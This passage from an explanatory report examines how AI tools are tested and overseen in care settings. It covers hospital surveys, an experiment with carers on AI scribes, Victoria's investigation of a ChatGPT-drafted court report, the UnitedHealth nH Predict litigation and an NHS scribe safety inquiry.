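The 26 care leaders can describe a problem, but they are too few to show how common it is. If 13 of them had agreed with a statement, the true share among care leaders could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, even if the researchers had picked the 26 at random. These leaders may also use more technology than most. In early 2025, 27% of the English providers who answered a government survey used no care technology, according to *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026).

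### How many hospitals test their tools

A nurse deciding whether to believe an alert would want to know if it has been tested on patients like hers. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

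Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than those that used models from the supplier of their patient record system. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger groups were also more likely to test locally. Patients need roughly the reverse, because a hospital that builds a model already knows a good deal about it, while one that buys a model has to find out how it performs on its own patients.

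In the 2024 round of the same survey, run by the American Hospital Association, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, so comparing them with Nong's exaggerates the improvement. The share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias.

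Usually one person, often the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. In 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for bias. Those who said yes could have meant anything from a full study to a quick look at the supplier's figures, and people responsible for the technology have some reason to answer favourably.

Many of the nurses who told Nurse.org that they did not use AI probably work in hospitals with predictive models. They may think of a deterioration score as part of the patient record rather than as AI, in which case staff surveys underestimate how many people receive AI outputs.

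The questions about testing covered predictive models, but hospitals are also adding generative AI, which can draft notes and messages. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had it in their patient record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. These tools are harder to test because someone has to compare a draft note with the conversation, whereas a prediction that a patient will deteriorate can be checked against what later happens to the patient.

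### What carers expect from human review

Employers promise the public that a person will check what the AI produces. Meers and colleagues, at the University of York, tested how much that promise matters in their experiment with carers. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment. The researchers do not claim the sample is representative. The publicly funded National Institute for Health and Care Research paid for the experiment.

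The carers read about a social worker's home assessment of Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during the visit. Depending on the version, the social worker took her own notes, used an AI scribe and checked its summary, or used the scribe without checking. The carers then rated nine aspects of the process from 1 to 5. The pattern appears in their ratings of five aspects.

| Whether the process... | Social worker's own notes | AI scribe, checked | AI scribe, unchecked |
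|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

The scribe with checked summaries did about as well as the social worker's own notes on six of the nine measures, including the first three in the table. Checking did not remove the concern about privacy, presumably because the software records the conversation whether or not anyone checks the summary.

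The experiment may overstate how much carers object to unchecked AI in particular. The social worker who typed her own notes also reviewed them, and no group read about one who relied on her own notes without reviewing them. Some of the low ratings could therefore reflect disapproval of any social worker who doesn't review her notes.

The carers in this study read about a thorough check, so a council that cites the study to show that the public accepts AI scribes would need to provide that check rather than a two-minute look.

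In their written comments, some carers wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. That person is present for the whole conversation and might notice a problem that is missing from the summary and that the social worker overlooked. Sending every summary to the person it describes would give a council a second reader with independent knowledge of the case. But some people would be too unwell or upset to read it, so the council would need another way to check their records.

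## Official investigations and lawsuits

Regulators and courts can demand documents that an employer would rarely give a researcher, such as internal emails, internet logs and staff targets. In a lawsuit, lawyers can also question managers under oath and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time.

These cases are a badly biased sample, because an accurate draft or a risk score that worked doesn't lead to an inquiry or a lawsuit, and neither does a failure that nobody notices. The investigated cases could look much the same whether AI drafts went seriously wrong once in 50 times or once in 10,000. The law also limits what each inquiry covers. For example, a privacy regulator examines how an organisation handled personal information, while a court hearing a contract claim examines whether a company kept its promises. A regulator bases its findings on evidence it has weighed, but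 a claim in a lawsuit is only one side's account until the other side admits it or a court accepts it.

### A court report in Victoria

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders and needed the report to decide on longer-term protection. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), examined the case in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

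The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. It later presented the same doll as a strength of the family, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also reduced the parents' behaviour to "alleged misconduct" and praised their care. This understated the danger to the child.

The parents may well have provided the doll, but the report was wrong about what the doll meant. Neither the worker nor the team manager who reviewed and approved the report noticed the error. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the weak risk assessment and odd language, including sentences that made no sense and American spellings. A current model would probably write more smoothly, giving the lawyer less reason to look closely.

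The department withdrew the report, replaced it and told the family. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but claimed to have checked the output and denied entering personal information. OVIC did not believe the denial. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them the tool, and names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Removing and reinserting the names would also have used up some of the time saved. OVIC made this finding on the balance of probabilities because the department's logs recorded visits to the ChatGPT website but not what anyone typed there.

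### How many others had used it

The worker's team had known about the ChatGPT use for at least three or four months. The department reviewed all 796 cases the unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. Reviewers looked for signs such as American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and excessive praise of parents. They sometimes disagreed, partly because the unit's work had other weaknesses that were hard to tell apart from the effects of ChatGPT.

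The true number could be well above or below 100. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of the cases in which nobody had used ChatGPT and caught 90% of the cases in which someone had, the true number would be about 70. If they wrongly flagged the same 5% but caught only half of the real cases, it would be about 130. The department found no other case in which the suspected use had distorted the assessment of risk as badly, and OVIC agreed after reading nine examples.

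Nearly 900 employees across the department, almost 13% of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website on work devices between July and December 2023. Some may only have been curious, while others may have used it on their own phones, which the logs would not include. The chief information officer emailed the 900 to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied. The department still maintained that this was "an isolated incident". That may be true of the harm in the court report, but it poorly describes how widely staff had opened ChatGPT.

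### Why the department's rules were not enough

The department argued that it already had suitable controls, and that the worker had broken several parts of its technology policy. It also cited online training in privacy and security, a code of conduct and its organisational values. Before the incident, its only education on the risks of generative AI was three sessions in May 2023 for managers and leaders, who were then supposed to discuss the subject with their teams.

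OVIC replied that the department could not expect anyone to learn how to use a new kind of tool from general rules. The department had no specific rule about ChatGPT, had not trained ordinary staff in its risks and had not restricted access to it. OVIC therefore found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. It held the department responsible for these failures even though the worker had broken the department's policy.

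The department issued guidance on generative AI in October 2023, too late to help the worker who wrote the report. The department told staff not to enter client information into public tools or use them for child protection queries. But it also told staff to weigh the benefits and risks for themselves, which weakened the prohibition, and it gave no realistic examples. It publicised the guidance in newsletters and emails. About 500 people attended each of two lunchtime talks on AI, but the talks were mostly about phishing and hackers.

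OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were too great "to be managed by policy and guidance alone". In September 2024 it ordered the department to:

- tell child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for their work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and scan regularly for similar ones;
- prevent these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software;
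- report every six months on how well these measures were working.

The department accepted the findings and agreed to comply. Ignoring the order would have been a criminal offence.

Blocking websites on the department's network makes copying a case file into a chatbot less convenient, but a worker can still do it on her own phone, where the department would have no log of the visit. The order also did not address the worker's wish to save time. OVIC was enforcing privacy law, so it examined the department's controls rather than its caseloads.

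### What has happened since

The order required the blocks from 5 November 2024 until 5 November 2026. During that time, the department could ask OVIC to relax the order if it had strong evidence that other controls would work. Unless OVIC has extended the order, the department can now decide whether to keep the blocks, though it must still follow the privacy principles.

In written answers to a parliamentary committee in 2026, OVIC said public bodies should concentrate on training staff, knowing what they put into AI tools, and being open with the public about AI use. The state government had told OVIC in 2024 that its organisations generally knew about their formal AI projects but knew much less about how individual employees were using AI. Other organisations have also reported to OVIC that staff entered personal information into public tools.

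In OVIC's 2024 monitoring, 20% of Victorian public bodies reported using generative AI, 26% planned to, 48% did not use it and 5% were unsure. Some of the 48% may have been mistaken, since an organisation with no AI project can have hundreds of employees using a chatbot. OVIC is repeating the questions in 2026, but the answers will again depend on what each organisation knows about its staff's use of AI.

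### A forecast of when care should end

A dispute in the United States concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that the employer supplied. UnitedHealth Group acquired it in 2020 when it bought the care management business naviHealth. The group's subsidiary UnitedHealthcare sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that older people can choose instead of the government's own Medicare cover. These plans pay for some care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the algorithm estimates how much care a patient needs and gives a target discharge date.

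This kind of forecast can be useful for planning. Suppose patients with a certain injury need 20 days of rehabilitation on average, but some are ready after 14 and others need 28. A case manager who expects a patient to leave on day 20 can arrange a wheelchair and help at home before then. But if the insurer treats the forecast as a limit and stops paying on day 20, everyone who recovers more slowly than average loses care they need.

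The central dispute is whether UnitedHealth used the forecast as a limit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days forecast. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee could extend a 20-day forecast by less than five hours. If it applied to the average across a caseload, an employee with 50 such patients could exceed the 1,000 forecast days by 10 days in total. One patient who needed an extra 15 days would put her over the target unless others left earlier than forecast.

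Former patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Citing STAT, they alleged that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow its AI model, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. No court has found that this happened. UnitedHealth has said that the model is only a guide and does not decide coverage.

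The lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fell at home. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a broken leg and ankle, and that he received physical therapy in early July. The company also admits that his plan did not pay for services he received after coverage was denied, but it denies that it owes his estate anything.

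The plaintiffs also allege that the model has a 90% error rate. If that figure came from appeals, it would be a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because people mostly appeal against decisions they think are wrong. For example, if an insurer refused 1,000 claims and nine of the ten patients who appealed won, 90% of appeals would have succeeded, but nobody would know how many of the other 990 refusals were right.

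### The Senate inquiry

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began investigating the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers (UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS) in spring 2023. Its staff reviewed more than 280,000 documents, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials*, and published their findings in *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024.

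All three insurers refused requests for care after a hospital stay far more often than requests for other care. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to an account filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025). Its refusal rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold.

The subcommittee linked these increases to nH Predict because they happened while UnitedHealth was using it. But Axios (2024) reported that the company was also automating other parts of the approval process. The figures count refusals of prior authorisation, which usually comes before care begins, while a target discharge date matters most during care. They also do not show how many refusals were wrong. They are good evidence that patients found it harder to get this care approved, but weak evidence that case managers were following a forecast.

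The inquiry also relied partly on earlier journalism. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and cited STAT's work at least ten times, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The staff had their own evidence on refusal rates from the insurers' documents, but their citations of STAT are not a second source for the 1% target.

### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty to deal fairly (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The plaintiffs say their plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court has to consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and it could find a breach without deciding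 how accurate nH Predict is.

In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed the plaintiffs to obtain these records because the case depended on the promises in the plan documents. The order is not a finding that the technology had that purpose.

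The best evidence would be the dates when patients' cover ended. If clinicians were deciding case by case, those dates should be scattered around the forecasts, because some patients recover faster than others. A large cluster on the forecast day would suggest that the forecast was driving decisions. But a clinician may reasonably schedule a review for that day and find that many patients are ready to leave, so the plaintiffs would still need to compare these dates with those of similar patients whose case managers had no target. Records of who was disciplined, and for what, would help show whether staff were free to disagree.

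The case is still some way from trial. On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September, denying nearly all the allegations about its conduct. At that point the court had not certified a class, so it had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients.

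### Too little control, and allegedly too much

In Victoria, staff used a tool that the department had not chosen or tested, and the department could not see how they used it. The department needed clearer rules and a safe way for staff to save time. At UnitedHealth, management allegedly chose the tool, measured how far staff departed from its forecasts and punished those who departed too far. If the allegations are true, staff needed protection from the target of staying close to the forecasts, and more training in how to question a forecast would have helped them little.

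The same hospital might have no rule on chatbots and also press its nurses to follow a risk score. A single policy requiring human review would solve neither problem. The chatbot user's manager may not know there is any AI output to review, as Victoria's team manager may not have known. A nurse can review the score carefully and still follow it because she fears the consequences of overriding it. Allegheny's call screeners described milder pressure of this kind, although nobody had given them a numerical target.

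### Discipline for unchecked notes

The British Association of Social Workers, a professional body, has reported that some social workers have faced discipline for failing to check AI-written notes properly. These reports are not published findings, so they are weaker evidence of what went wrong and who was responsible than OVIC's investigation. But they suggest that individual workers are already facing the professional consequences the Ada Lovelace Institute warned of.

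An employer may have good reason to discipline someone who signs a record without reading it, but a fair hearing would also examine whether the employer had explained what to check, allowed time to check it and kept the recording. OVIC asked the Victorian department similar questions and did not accept a breach of general policy as a complete answer. An employer that left each worker to decide how carefully to check, as many councils in the institute's study did, would share responsibility for the result.

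Discipline can also discourage reporting. Suppose a social worker finds that the AI scribe invented a statement in a record she signed last month. If she expects a disciplinary hearing, she has a strong reason to correct the record without telling her manager. If she does, her colleagues will go on using the scribe without knowing about the fault.

### The safety investigation into NHS scribes

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients without assigning blame or legal liability, which may make staff more willing to describe their mistakes. In August 2026 it opened an investigation into AI scribes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting the tools faster, although nobody fully understands their effect on safety. National work has focused on efficiency, and the ways of recognising and reporting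 AI incidents are not yet reliable enough for anyone to be confident that new risks are being spotted.

HSSIB will study acute hospital care for adults, and is asking:

- how scribes have contributed to patient harm, or might do so;
- what risks they pose to patient safety;
- how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for the tools' safety.

The third question could reveal disagreements that don't show in written policies. A consultant may think the hospital has tested the scribe, the hospital may be relying on the supplier's paperwork, and the supplier may expect the consultant to find any errors. All three could be following the rules as they understand them while nobody measures how often the notes are wrong.

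HSSIB will analyse its findings using a framework developed for AI systems in general, and has invited patients, families, carers and staff to describe their experiences. People can report only the errors they notice, so HSSIB will probably be better able to explain how scribes cause harm than to estimate how often they do.

The investigation does not cover social work or general practice, where staff also use scribes. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027. By then, many hospitals will have chosen a scribe and decided how staff should check its notes.
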